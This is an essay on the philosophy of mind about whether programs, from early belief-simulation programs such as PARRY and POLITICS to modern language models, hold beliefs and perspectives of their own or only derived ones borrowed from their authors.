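# Do computer programs have beliefs and a point of view of their own, or only those of the people who made them?

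## What is being asked when a program is said to believe something

People who build and use computer programs often describe them as believing, knowing or inferring things. Since the 1960s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether such descriptions are ever literally true, and about whether the beliefs would be the program's own or those of the people who made it. In the early decades the argument was about programs that researchers wrote by hand, sometimes to imitate the beliefs of a particular person. Today it is mostly about language models such as ChatGPT, which developers train to continue text, using large amounts of human writing, and usually train further to answer as an assistant.

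A remark about a chess program illustrates most of the difficulty in saying that a program believes something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a chess program's designer criticise a rival program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The criticism was useful, because less valuable pieces can attack an early queen, and the designer added that one could count on chasing this one around the board. Yet Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program was roughly synonymous with "I should get my queen out early". The program had plenty of explicit representations, and the habit emerged from the way it processed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* retells the story as an objection to the theory that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head.

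Suppose a chess program scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring it out early, even though the programmer wrote no rule about queens and may advise beginners against doing this.

The program's pattern of play may be enough to make the designer's remark true. But if a belief requires some corresponding item stored in the program, the remark may be false, or true only as a loose way of talking. It is also unclear whether the thought would belong to the program or to the programmer, whose choices produced the habit but who may think it a bad one.

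### Belief

In philosophy, "belief" covers much more than creeds and considered opinions. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and one of their examples is the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Most of the time, we aren't using most of our beliefs, but we still hold them. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

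A belief is about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a misleading word because it has no special connection to intending to act. "Aboutness" is plainer and means the same. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A belief can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when children believe in Santa Claus. And unlike an iceberg, a belief can be false.

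Beliefs also work in combination. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet and believes that umbrellas keep the water off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses this case to show why no single piece of behaviour corresponds to a single belief. A person can also infer a new belief from two others, and the new belief then influences what she does.

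That link to action separates believing something from merely storing it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He possesses its information in a sense, but not in the sense we need when we say that a chess computer uses information to choose a move. Affecting behaviour is not enough to make a representation a belief, however, because goals affect behaviour too. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that represents an earthquake, where it matters a good deal whether the system believes that the earthquake has happened or has the earthquake as its goal.

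Philosophers differ over which of these features is fundamental. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an inner representation of it that one can use to draw inferences and work out how to get what one wants. Dispositionalists look to the pattern of what a creature does and would do, such as agreeing when asked, showing surprise when things turn out otherwise, and relying on the belief in its plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and a dispositionalist sees no need to examine his insides before saying so.

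The chess program is a hard case for these accounts. A representationalist will not find the queen belief written down anywhere in the program, and may say that the habit is a rule the program follows and not something it believes. The language-of-thought theory allows for this, since it requires the data a thinker works on to be explicit but lets some of the rules stay implicit in the machinery. A dispositionalist has more evidence of a belief, since the program relies on early queen moves game after game. But this is only a small part of the usual pattern, because the program cannot agree with anyone about queens or be surprised when the policy fails.

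### Original, derived and as-if aboutness

Many things besides beliefs are about something, including sentences, maps, films and road signs. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle sorted the cases by comparing three statements: "I am thirsty," "My lawn is thirsty," and "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty.'"

A state has original aboutness if it is about something without getting that aboutness from anyone else's thoughts or uses. Searle's word for this is "intrinsic". For example, a thirsty person's desire to drink is about drinking whether or not anyone interprets or uses that person. A commuter's belief that the bus is late is another example.

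The French sentence really does mean something, because French speakers use it in a certain way. The same sounds might have meant something else, or nothing. This is derived aboutness, which is real but comes from the people who make or use a thing. A road sign showing a leaping deer is about deer in this way.

We call a dry lawn "thirsty" because a person that dry would be thirsty, and we say in the same way that water "wants" to run downhill. Neither the lawn's dryness nor the water's movement is about anything. Searle adds that such as-if aboutness is not another kind of aboutness, only behaviour that is convenient to describe as though it were about something.

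One odd feature of derived aboutness is that what a state is about can change while the mechanism stays the same. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate this with a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and so do some slugs. The state counts as a signal for quarters, and accepting a slug counts as a mistake, because the people who design, own and use the machine all intend it to accept quarters. If they ship the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins are indistinguishable from quarters to a standard machine, the state becomes a signal for the local coin, and the American quarter counts as a slug.

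Derived aboutness can also arise when no person is present. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a page that comes loose from a biography of Shakespeare and blows into a malfunctioning photocopier. The accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare because a causal chain links them to a biographer who was writing about him.

Meaning derived from people can still be literal. People gave a town map its meaning, and the map is literally about the town. If it shows a bridge that isn't there, the map is wrong, and a driver misled by it can fairly complain to the publisher. Searle thinks the aboutness of a map depends entirely on human minds, yet he says outright that there is nothing metaphorical in calling a map a correct representation of California. With machines, it is easy to mistake derived meaning for mere metaphor. Dennett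 and Haugeland call the drink machine a textbook case of derived intentionality, and then report that believers in original aboutness, including Searle, would call talk of its perceptions "just metaphor".

The two descriptions are consistent only if they apply to different words. The machine's state can literally signal a quarter, as a fuel gauge signals an empty tank, without the machine perceiving a quarter or believing that one has arrived. A town map likewise represents the bridge without believing that it exists. So showing that a program's output is really about the world may not show that the program believes anything. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that a language model's words are genuinely about things because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even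 if this is right, it does not entitle anyone to credit the model with mental states.

### Perspective and felt experience

The phrase "point of view" is ambiguous when applied to a program. Hilary Putnam's *Machines with a Point of View* reviews a 1981 book by Margaret Boden on computational models in psychology. Boden wrote that we now have "machines with a point of view of their own", with a subjective model of the world that they use in deliberating. Putnam observed that Boden denies in the same book that computers could be conscious, or could literally have intentional states.

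Part of the tension goes away once "subjective" has two senses. In the thin sense, a subjective view is a partial and particular way of representing the world that guides what a system does. Call this perspective. The chess program is a fair candidate. It plays one side of the board, it weighs only what its scoring formula counts, it leaves out the opponent's nerves and the clock on the wall, and its moves follow from all this. In the thick sense, subjectivity is felt experience: there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. A program could have a perspective and feel nothing. (Boden's other denial is harder to fit in, because a perspective is a way of representing and so needs aboutness of some kind, though derived aboutness might do.)

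Philosophers have often treated belief and consciousness separately. Jerry Fodor, the main defender of the language-of-thought theory, listed three mysteries about how anything material could have a mind: how it could be conscious, how its states could mean something, and how it could be rational. His theory addresses rationality and part of the problem of meaning, but barely covers consciousness. Most of the dispute over programs is likewise about belief and perspective. Consciousness comes up when someone makes it a condition of belief, as Searle comes close to doing when he writes that aboutness and the other mental notions can be fully understood as mental only through their relation to consciousness.

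### Two independent questions

"Does the program believe it?" runs together a question about a word and a question about where some content came from.

The question about the word is whether the speaker uses "believes" literally, meaning what we mean when we say it of a person, or figuratively, as a metaphor or a convenience. One way to find out is to challenge the speaker. A friend who tells you to look at Orion's belt is not thinking about the fiction involved, but would admit at once that no hunter is standing up there. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) uses this comparison for the way people treat a chatbot's statements, and draws on Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, who holds that people who talk with chatbots are engaged in make-believe and are not deluded. The success of a prediction will not settle the matter. As Dennett noted in 1971, a player who thinks in terms of the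 chess computer's beliefs will predict the same moves as one who thinks in terms of its information store. (He called the method of predicting a system as a rational agent the intentional stance.)

The question about content is whether a program's states are about things in their own right or only because of the program's authors. "Author" here means anyone whose choices or words shape the content: the programmer, the writers of the training text, and the people who rate or specify a model's answers.

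Neither answer settles the other, so there are four combinations, and each has some support. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that "can know and believe things" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). The psychologist Alison Gopnik sees a language model as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into the view that a model's text is meaningful only because its human sources were, and that the model itself has no beliefs.

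The mixed combinations are less familiar. Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. Dretske held that the magnet represents the direction of safe water, though nobody gave it that job, and that the bacterium is too simple to literally have beliefs. He thought that how rich a creature's representations must be to count as beliefs was mostly a matter of terminology. Dennett and Haugeland favour an approach on which even human mental states lack original aboutness. That would allow a program to literally believe things, even if its beliefs got their content from its designers.

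| | The content is the program's own | The content comes from its authors |
|---|---|---|
| **"Believes" is literal** | The chess program really thinks the queen should come out early, and the thought is its own. Held by Cappelen and Dever, about ChatGPT. | The program really thinks so, and what the thought is about derives from its programmer. Dennett and Haugeland's approach leaves room for this. |
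| **"Believes" is figurative** | The program's states track the board without borrowing their aboutness from anyone, but "thinks" is shorthand. Dretske's view of bacteria has this form. | "Thinks" is shorthand, and any meaning in the program is the programmer's. Gopnik's view of language models has this form. |

Some positions don't fit in the table. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model's sentences have no meaning, and that a reader who finds meaning in them is in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote them. If the sentences are about something only in this pretend sense, they have no content that could belong to either the program or the people who made it.

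Other writers don't say whether "believes" is literal, and define a related term instead. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) would reserve "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. He writes that a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. He refers to the "quasi-beliefs" of language models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The claim that a program has a quasi-belief can be literally true, but it is different from the claim people make when they say that another person believes something. Someone can accept that a program has quasi-beliefs while leaving open whether any program has beliefs.

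## Early programs written to reason like a particular kind of person

The chess program tended to move its queen early as a by-product of its scoring. From the late 1950s, a few researchers wrote programs that were biased on purpose. Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, wanted a program that would respond to political claims as a right-wing American politician would. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, wrote one program that imitated a neurotic patient and another that imitated a paranoid one. In the late 1970s Jaime Carbonell, a doctoral student at Yale, wrote one that could interpret an event as a conservative or a liberal would.

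These programs, which Margaret Boden later discussed at length, made the question about belief concrete. Each contained items that its author called beliefs, and one could ask who had put each item there. The authors were mainly interested in people. Abelson and his co-author J. Douglas Carroll hoped that simulation would force them to state their assumptions about human belief explicitly and show them what followed from those assumptions.

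### Denial and rationalisation in the ideology machine

Abelson and Carroll described their "ideology machine" in a 1965 paper, *Computer Simulation of Individual Belief Systems*. They identified the person it portrayed only as "a well-known right-winger". Wardrip-Fruin (2008) recounts in *EP 4.3* that by 1973 Abelson was willing to name him as Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, who saw world politics as a struggle between good and evil.

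A belief in this program is a pair made of a concept and a predicate, such as "Cuba" and "subverts Latin America". A pair can be part of a larger one, as when the concept "Russia" is paired with the predicate "controls Cuba's subversion of Latin America". The memory also sorts things into kinds. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate in 1952 and 1956, comes under "Liberals", which comes under "Left-wingers". Every concept and predicate also has a number showing how favourably the imagined believer regards it.

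The user types in a claim and says who made it, for example that Stevenson claims Cuba threatens Latin America. The program's response depends mostly on the numbers. If a well-regarded source reports that a good actor has done something good, the program expresses joy and stores the claim as a new belief. If such a source reports that a bad actor has done something bad, the program expresses regret and stores that claim too. If the source is disliked, or the claim is that a good actor has behaved badly or a bad actor well, the program tries to resolve the conflict.

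One method is denial, in which the program constructs the opposite of the claim and tries to find that opposite credible. The program treats a statement as credible if it is already in memory, and as not credible if its opposite is. Otherwise it searches for supporting cases. To assess "Liberals support anti-colonial policies", it goes through the liberals in its memory and checks whether each one has done something of that sort, such as Stevenson's opposition to Portugal over Angola. At least half of them must pass, so two out of four would be enough. If the search fails, the program can try again with broader categories.

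This test is not especially right-wing, and it is not an absurd way to generalise roughly from examples. The bias comes from when the program uses it. When given unwelcome news, the program searches for evidence on one side, and half the cases are enough to support that side.

The other method is rationalisation, which accepts that the thing happened but takes the responsibility away from the actor. The program has three ways of doing this:

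- It can find someone else who controls the actor. If the believer thinks well of Cambodia and Cambodia does something bad, the stored belief "Red China controls Cambodia" moves the blame to China.
- It can treat the action as an accidental result of something else that the actor meant to do.
- It can find a later consequence that makes the action look different. Abelson and Carroll's own example is the unwelcome thought that "my simulation produced silly results", which the program can rescue if it has also stored the belief that silly results enrich one's understanding.

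When one of these excuses works, the program records it and tries the same kind first when a related problem comes up. Over time it can develop a style of rationalising, which Abelson and Carroll described as "paranoid", "apologetic", "Polyannic" or some blend of these. The style depends on which excuses happen to succeed with the beliefs in memory and on the order in which the user presents the claims, and nobody types it in. In this respect it is like the chess program's queen habit, although Abelson and Carroll were hoping for something like this.

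The program's credibility test can generalise from one suitable action to a whole class of actions, but not from one liberal to all liberals. Abelson and a colleague named Gilson also asked people questions to see whether they reason this way. Their subjects were more willing to generalise over predicates than over concepts, but the difference was not large, so the study gave only weak evidence that this rule resembled a human habit.

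### Colby's two patients

Colby had trained as a psychoanalyst, and his first program, described in 1963, simulated what he called a neurotic process. He based it on a woman in long-term analysis. The program stored sentences standing for her beliefs, some of which conflicted, such as a belief that she hated her father and a belief that she ought to love him. When the program was about to express a forbidden thought, it altered the sentence, using operations based on Freud's defence mechanisms, until the thought caused less conflict. It might change the object, so that she hated someone other than her father, change the subject, so that someone else hated him, or replace the hatred with its opposite.

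The paranoid program, PARRY, dates from 1971 and went through several versions. Its character is a 28-year-old post office clerk who has quarrelled with a bookmaker and thinks gangsters are now after him. A psychiatrist interviews the clerk by teletype for about half an hour, as though meeting a new patient. In *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model*, Faught (1977) describes the third version, which he wrote under Colby's supervision.

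The theory behind PARRY is that paranoid people blame others to avoid humiliation. Suppose the interviewer asks the clerk why he has so few friends. The program interprets the question and looks for any implication that the clerk is inadequate. When it finds one, it runs a sort of rehearsal of admitting the fault. The rehearsal predicts humiliation, which serves as a warning not to go ahead. The program then rehearses blaming other people. This produces no warning, so the program adopts that response, and the psychiatrist reads a complaint about how other people behave.

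Faught built this from two kinds of rules, those that interpret the situation and those that specify actions. Both kinds can depend on what the interviewer has typed, the program's stored beliefs and six emotion variables, which rise when triggered and then fade. When several rules apply at once, the program carries out the action with the strongest emotional value. A separate list of inference rules derives new beliefs from old ones.

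He also explained that a program of this kind needs stored beliefs to respond to things that are absent, like the gangsters. A system without internal representations can only react to what is in front of it. The clerk's beliefs combine with something like wishes to affect what the program types.

Earlier versions of PARRY had special procedures for producing paranoid behaviour. In the third version, Faught wanted the same machinery to produce both paranoid and normal behaviour, and he concluded that paranoia could be explained as "an extremely skewed use of normal processes". On this account, the bias lies largely in how the program regularly gets from some beliefs to others. If the beliefs about gangsters were removed from the clerk's memory, the program would still respond to embarrassing questions by blaming someone.

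PARRY's content came from several people. Colby supplied the theory of humiliation and invented the clerk. The idea of a defence mechanism came from Freud, and Faught took his account of the emotions from the psychologists Silvan Tomkins and Carroll Izard. No actual patient had the clerk's beliefs, whereas the ideology machine was modelled on a living person.

### One news story, step by step

Mallery (1994), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, calls Carbonell's program, POLITICS, an update of Abelson's "Goldwater machine", and its conservative was again modelled on Goldwater. But Carbonell put the bias in the person's goals instead. He thought that people of different ideologies could share the same facts and reason in the same way, yet understand an event differently because their goals directed their attention to different consequences. His 1979 thesis, *Subjective Understanding*, takes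 its name from this idea.

*The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) includes a run of a program on a story about the treaty that gave the Panama Canal to Panama, then a bitter issue in American politics. The user first tells the program to interpret the story as an American conservative would. The table shows the run step by step, with the material that people had supplied in the right-hand column.

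| What the program does | What a person had written in |
|---|---|
| It reads that Congress is expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty. | The news sentence, and the rules for turning English into the program's own notation. |
| It matches the sentence to a script, a stored outline of a familiar kind of event. It infers that Congress will vote in favour and that the treaty will take effect. | The script for votes in a legislature. |
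| It looks up the treaty and finds that control of the Canal Zone will pass from the United States to Panama. | The main provisions of the treaty. |
| It compares this result with American goals and reports two violations. The country will lose military strength, and it will be less able to deter Soviet aggression. | The conservative's goals for America, which are to contain communism and, as a means to that, to keep a strong defence. |
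| It infers that the Soviet Union will try to control the canal. | The conservative's view that the main Soviet goal is to dominate the world. |
| Asked how this might happen, it answers that Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, is a communist and will let the Soviet Union control the country. | Apparently the label "communist", since the news sentence does not mention Torrijos. |
| Asked what America should do to prevent it, it answers that Congress should vote against the treaty. | General strategies for blocking an opponent's plan. |

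Carbonell used about forty of these general strategies, none of them specific to the Cold War. In one of his examples, a prison guard who doesn't know how a prisoner plans to escape asks himself what he would do in the prisoner's place, and then keeps the keys out of reach. POLITICS reasons about the canal in much the same way, by constructing a plan for the other side and looking for a step to block.

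The user can ask the program to reason as a liberal instead. The steps up to the transfer of the Canal Zone should be the same, because the script and the treaty haven't changed, but the program then compares the transfer with different goals. In the liberal model, the main goal of both the United States and the Soviet Union is to maintain world peace, and humanitarian goals matter more than a strong defence, so a loss of military strength counts for less. The story about a Soviet takeover also loses its main support, because the liberal model does not include a Soviet goal of dominating the world.

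I'd expect most readers to have noticed the remark about Torrijos.

The label "communist" is a strange thing to find among facts that both ideologies are supposed to share. Someone had to decide whether to put it there or only in the conservative ideology. If the liberal has it too, the shared facts are slanted. If only the conservative has it, the two ideologies differ in their factual beliefs as well as their goals, and Carbonell's thesis needs qualifying.

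People supplied almost every premise in the right-hand column, and Mallery observes that programs of this type never grew beyond small hand-built worlds because a programmer had to enter so much background knowledge for each subject. But nothing in the table suggests that anyone entered the advice to vote against the treaty. The program derived it from the other items, without any estimate of how likely a Soviet takeover was. A careful person would want that estimate before giving the same advice.

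### Could psychiatrists tell PARRY from a patient?

Unusually, Colby's group tested its program, PARRY, against the people it was meant to resemble. In a study published in 1972, eight psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real paranoid patients by teletype and rated how paranoid the answers were. The group also mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong. The group gave the same task to 100 computer scientists, and of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 wrong.

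Both results are what one would expect from guessing, but they don't prove that the judges could do no better. With only 41 replies, the true success rate among psychiatrists could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent, and more than half of those who received the transcripts never answered.

PARRY also benefited from imitating a paranoid patient. Programs of the time often misunderstood what people typed, and an irrelevant or hostile reply usually revealed that they were programs. Coming from a man who suspected the interviewer of working for gangsters, such a reply looked like a symptom. It would have been much harder for a program to pass as a cheerful, talkative person.

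Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversational program ELIZA, thought this way of validating a model was ridiculous. Wardrip-Fruin points out that in 1966 Weizenbaum had admired Abelson and Carroll's work and hoped that ELIZA might one day build up a "belief structure" of the person talking to it. But in 1974 he mocked the validation method in a published letter announcing a simulation of infantile autism. The program printed a blank in response to whatever the user typed, which on Weizenbaum's crude picture of autism was how a patient would respond. He said he had validated it by the method of an old advertisement for liver pills ("Seven New York doctors say..."), a method he said Colby had since used so brilliantly.

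The joke works against anyone who treats a match in behaviour as enough evidence that a model explains a mental condition. It is less effective against PARRY as a whole, because Weizenbaum's program is only a loop and PARRY has a mechanism that one can inspect and compare with a theory. Colby's group also came to stress the method's limits. In 1980 he and three colleagues published another study of whether psychiatrists could distinguish the simulation from real paranoia, and its subtitle refers to "the limitations of Turing-like tests as measures of the adequacy of simulation".

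The argument continued in 1981, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Colby's article *Modeling a Paranoid Mind* with his reply and commentaries, including Carbonell's *Issues in computer modeling of cognitive phenomena*. Three commentators cited David Rosenhan's *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), which reported that sane people had gained admission to psychiatric hospitals by saying that they heard voices. Later investigators have raised serious doubts about Rosenhan's study, but if it was even roughly right, psychiatrists can mistake a healthy person for a patient, and it is less impressive that they mistook a program for one. Colby cited his group's 1980 paper on the limits of the test in both the article and the reply.

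Colby and three of the commentators also cited *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in which Searle had argued the year before that running a program is never enough for understanding. The psychiatrists' test can't settle that dispute, because a printed transcript of a real patient would pass every time even though a sheet of paper has no beliefs. The test measures whether half an hour of typed answers contains any clue that a machine produced them. For a dispositionalist, this is a small and unusual sample of the behaviour that matters. A representationalist wants to know what is inside the program, and in PARRY's case could read the list of beliefs in the appendix to Faught's thesis. The disagreement is over whether the items on that list are really beliefs.

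### The author's opinions and the author's portrayal

The items, whatever they are, do not record what the programmers thought about politics or gangsters. Colby did not believe that bookmakers' friends were after him. Abelson was portraying Goldwater, and the program would have defended Goldwater's views whether or not Abelson agreed with any of them. POLITICS is the clearest example, because one man wrote both ideologies, and he couldn't have believed both that the main Soviet goal was world domination and that it was world peace.

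So the claim that a program's beliefs are its programmer's beliefs is false of these programs if it means that the two share opinions. A more plausible version is that a program's content depends on its programmer's beliefs about other people's minds, as it did here. Carbonell presumably believed that American conservatives see the Soviet Union as bent on world domination, and Colby believed that a paranoid man would rather blame others than feel humiliated.

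A portrayal can also carry its author's views in less obvious ways. According to Mallery, anyone who translates political language into a formal notation has to settle on one precise reading, and will tend to use his own experience and categories instead of those of the politician he is trying to model. An author can therefore disagree with everything the portrayed conservative says and still have decided which distinctions that conservative can draw. Goldwater might have objected on these grounds that the ideology machine showed what a Yale psychologist thought a right-winger was like.

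People who think a program's beliefs are borrowed can compare such programs to fictional characters. A villain can have opinions that the novelist detests, but only those that the novelist's words provide. Opponents of this view can reply that a villain never works anything out after the book is finished. POLITICS took a sentence about Congress and produced a recommendation that the program's author had not written down and may have thought was wrong.

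## The case that a program's beliefs are borrowed from its authors

POLITICS advised against the Panama Canal treaty, although nobody had typed that advice in. Someone who thinks programs only borrow their beliefs can still say the advice came from Carbonell, because people like him supplied everything the program used to reach it. This argument is much older than electronic computers.

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any truths. She did expect mathematicians to learn from it, because they would have to rearrange their formulas to suit the engine and would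 see them in a new light.

Lovelace was writing about originality, and she did not ask whether the numbers on the engine's wheels would mean anything to the engine. So even if she was right, it takes further argument to show that a program's beliefs belong to its author, and later writers have argued for this in rather different ways.

### Samuel's reply to Wiener

By 1960 Lovelace's remark had become a popular saying, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought the saying was wrong and that believing it was dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used game-playing programs as evidence. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and its human opponents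 soon find it rigid. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have fitted best with winning, and then uses those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned this way, could clearly outplay its programmer.

He concluded that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He also worried that machines were too fast for people, who might in principle understand everything a machine did, but only long after it had done it.

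Samuel, who worked at IBM, replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. Wiener had retold the story of the fisherman who releases a genie and learns that it has vowed to destroy him. Samuel objected that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, the intentions it seems to have are either "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules.

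The phrase about subsidiary intentions makes Samuel's position much harder to refute than the popular saying, because it allows a machine to do things its programmer never foresaw and would have hated. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. The owner did not intend this, but the factory has no intention of its own either, since every bottle serves the one goal a person gave it. Samuel can say that the machine carried out a badly chosen human instruction.

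Wiener had once held a similar view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener claimed that the danger of machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. So the two men may have disagreed less about whether machines have wills than about whether people could keep up with them. Samuel thought that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified".

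The weak point in Samuel's reply is his assumption that people could not have wills if their actions had mechanical causes. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines do. He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd. But many philosophers think that human actions have mechanical causes and that people have wills anyway, because an intention can follow by regular steps from genes and upbringing and still be the person's own. Samuel therefore needed some other difference between a person and a machine, and Margaret Boden proposed one.

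### Where the reasons for a purpose run out

Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, was much more sympathetic than Samuel to the idea that machines can have purposes. Her 1972 book, *Purposive Explanation in Psychology*, addressed the old puzzle of how a goal that does not exist yet can affect what someone does now. Colby (1973), who wrote PARRY, summarised her solution in a review. The system's present model of the future state directs its behaviour, and the future state itself does nothing. A program can contain such a model too. Boden also argued that purposes and mechanisms provide complementary explanations of an action, so finding a mechanism inside something does not show that it has no purposes.

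Boden does not credit programs with real purposes because of how explanations of purpose end. If someone asks why you did a thing, and then why you wanted that, the answers eventually reach something that interests you for its own sake. In *Human Values in a Mechanistic Universe*, Boden (1977) calls these interests "intrinsic" and the places where explanation ends "stopping-points", and refers readers to the 1972 book for the details.

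Another of her papers gives a useful example, though she used it to show how complicated intentions are. William Stephenson (2006) retells it in *Intentionality: Or How to Buy a Loaf of Bread*. Six men are waiting to buy bread. One is hungry and will probably eat his loaf at once. Another has designs on a starving and beautiful girl around the corner and wants to give his loaf to her. A third means to sell his loaves at a profit. A fourth cuts his into cubes and lays them in a line to the royal palace, because the King has promised a princess's hand to whoever does so. They share the intention of buying bread, and a shopkeeper could not tell from the purchase what each is after. But in every case, the questions end with something the man himself wants.

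With POLITICS, the same questions lead instead to Carbonell's curiosity. The program looked for a way to stop the treaty because the treaty conflicted with a stored goal of containing communism. Carbonell had put that goal there because he wanted to understand how people's ideologies affect the way they interpret the news. The program did not care about containing communism, and Carbonell need not have cared about it either.

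Boden concluded that a program's purposes and subjectivity are metaphorical. She thought the metaphor was useful to psychologists because a program can show how an inner model of the world guides action. In the same way, a plastic heart can show a student how the valves work without pumping blood.

Calling a program's purposes "metaphorical" arguably goes further than her argument supports. The purposes could be real but borrowed, like the meaning of a town map. The argument about stopping-points most directly supports a claim about whose interests lie behind the purposes.

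In his review of her 1981 book, Putnam complained that she switched between a "disclaimer mode" and a "selling mode", and that she credited machines with a point of view of their own in the second. The phrase is harmless if it means only a perspective in the thin sense, which POLITICS has. That perspective belongs to the program much as a fictional detective's theory of the murder belongs to the detective rather than the novelist.

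But Boden also wrote that such machines suggest how "subjectivity, purpose and freedom can characterise parts of the material world". If a machine's subjectivity is only metaphorical, the machine is not one of those parts and can only help to explain how something else, such as a person, might have subjectivity. Putnam's complaint seems fair to that extent.

### Boden's later view that computers do not care

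In a later paper, *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) argued that a system is more autonomous the more it generated its own controlling mechanisms, rather than having them imposed from outside. Her examples included simulated insect-like robots whose neural networks adapted over many generations. If a task did not require whiskers, the network could lose its links to them and use the spare units for the eyes. No programmer had asked for that, so on this measure the robots have more autonomy than POLITICS, though it does not follow that anything matters to them.

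In 2018, Margaret Boden's main point became that computers don't care about anything. Her *Robot says: Whatever* begins with Henry James's character John Marcher, who learns too late that no other person has ever really mattered to him. Boden wrote that this sets him apart from other people but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions* summarises how she contrasted them with living creatures, which must find food, warmth and shelter to stay alive and have bodily mechanisms for meeting those needs. She wrote of a program's apparent anxiety that "the computer couldn't care less". Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her as saying that a computer's "goals" are "empty of feeling".

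If she is right, PARRY's clerk does not dread humiliation. One of the program's emotion variables goes up and the output changes, but nothing bad is about to happen to the program.

The philosophy blog Conscious Entities agreed that no computer of the time had motives like a human's, but was not persuaded that computers never could. Boden's argument seemed to rest heavily on social life, but a child who grew up without social contact would presumably still want things, and it is not obvious why computers could not take part in social life. One of the blog's readers argued that machines already have motives, since a robot vacuum cleaner that heads for a power outlet when its battery runs low is doing what a hungry animal does.

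Boden's account of stopping-points suggests an answer to that reader. The cleaner recharges so that it can go on cleaning, and it cleans because its owner wants a clean floor. A hungry man eats because he is hungry. One can ask why human beings get hungry, and the answer will involve evolution, but evolution has no interests that the man's hunger could be serving. (Dennett thinks evolution is enough like a designer to make human aboutness derived too.)

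The blog's other objection is harder to answer. If future engineers built a machine with real needs, the explanation of its purposes would end with those needs, even though people had built it. Boden's argument therefore depends on whether machines can have needs, and the fact that people make them cannot settle that.

### The argument in numbered steps

Boden's argument is about purposes, and it needs one more idea to reach beliefs. A belief can be mistaken. When the soft-drink machine takes a slug for a quarter, the state it goes into counts as a mistake because of what people want the machine to do. If that holds generally, then what a state is for helps to determine what it is about. The strongest version of the borrowing view can then go like this:

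1. People wrote or chose the program's instructions, data and goals.
2. What a program's state is about depends on what the state is for.
3. An explanation of what something is for ends with something that somebody wants for its own sake.
4. A program wants nothing for its own sake, though the people who make and use it do.
5. So a program's states have only derived aboutness, which comes from those people.
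6. A belief is a thinker's own only if it has original aboutness.
7. So a program has no beliefs of its own, and any that it does have are borrowed from people.

People who defend this view often say that everything in a program is "derived" from its authors. That can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Calling a program's beliefs borrowed can mean that its authors caused what is in the program. But causing a state is not enough to make it borrowed. When a teacher causes a pupil to believe that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the belief is still the pupil's own.

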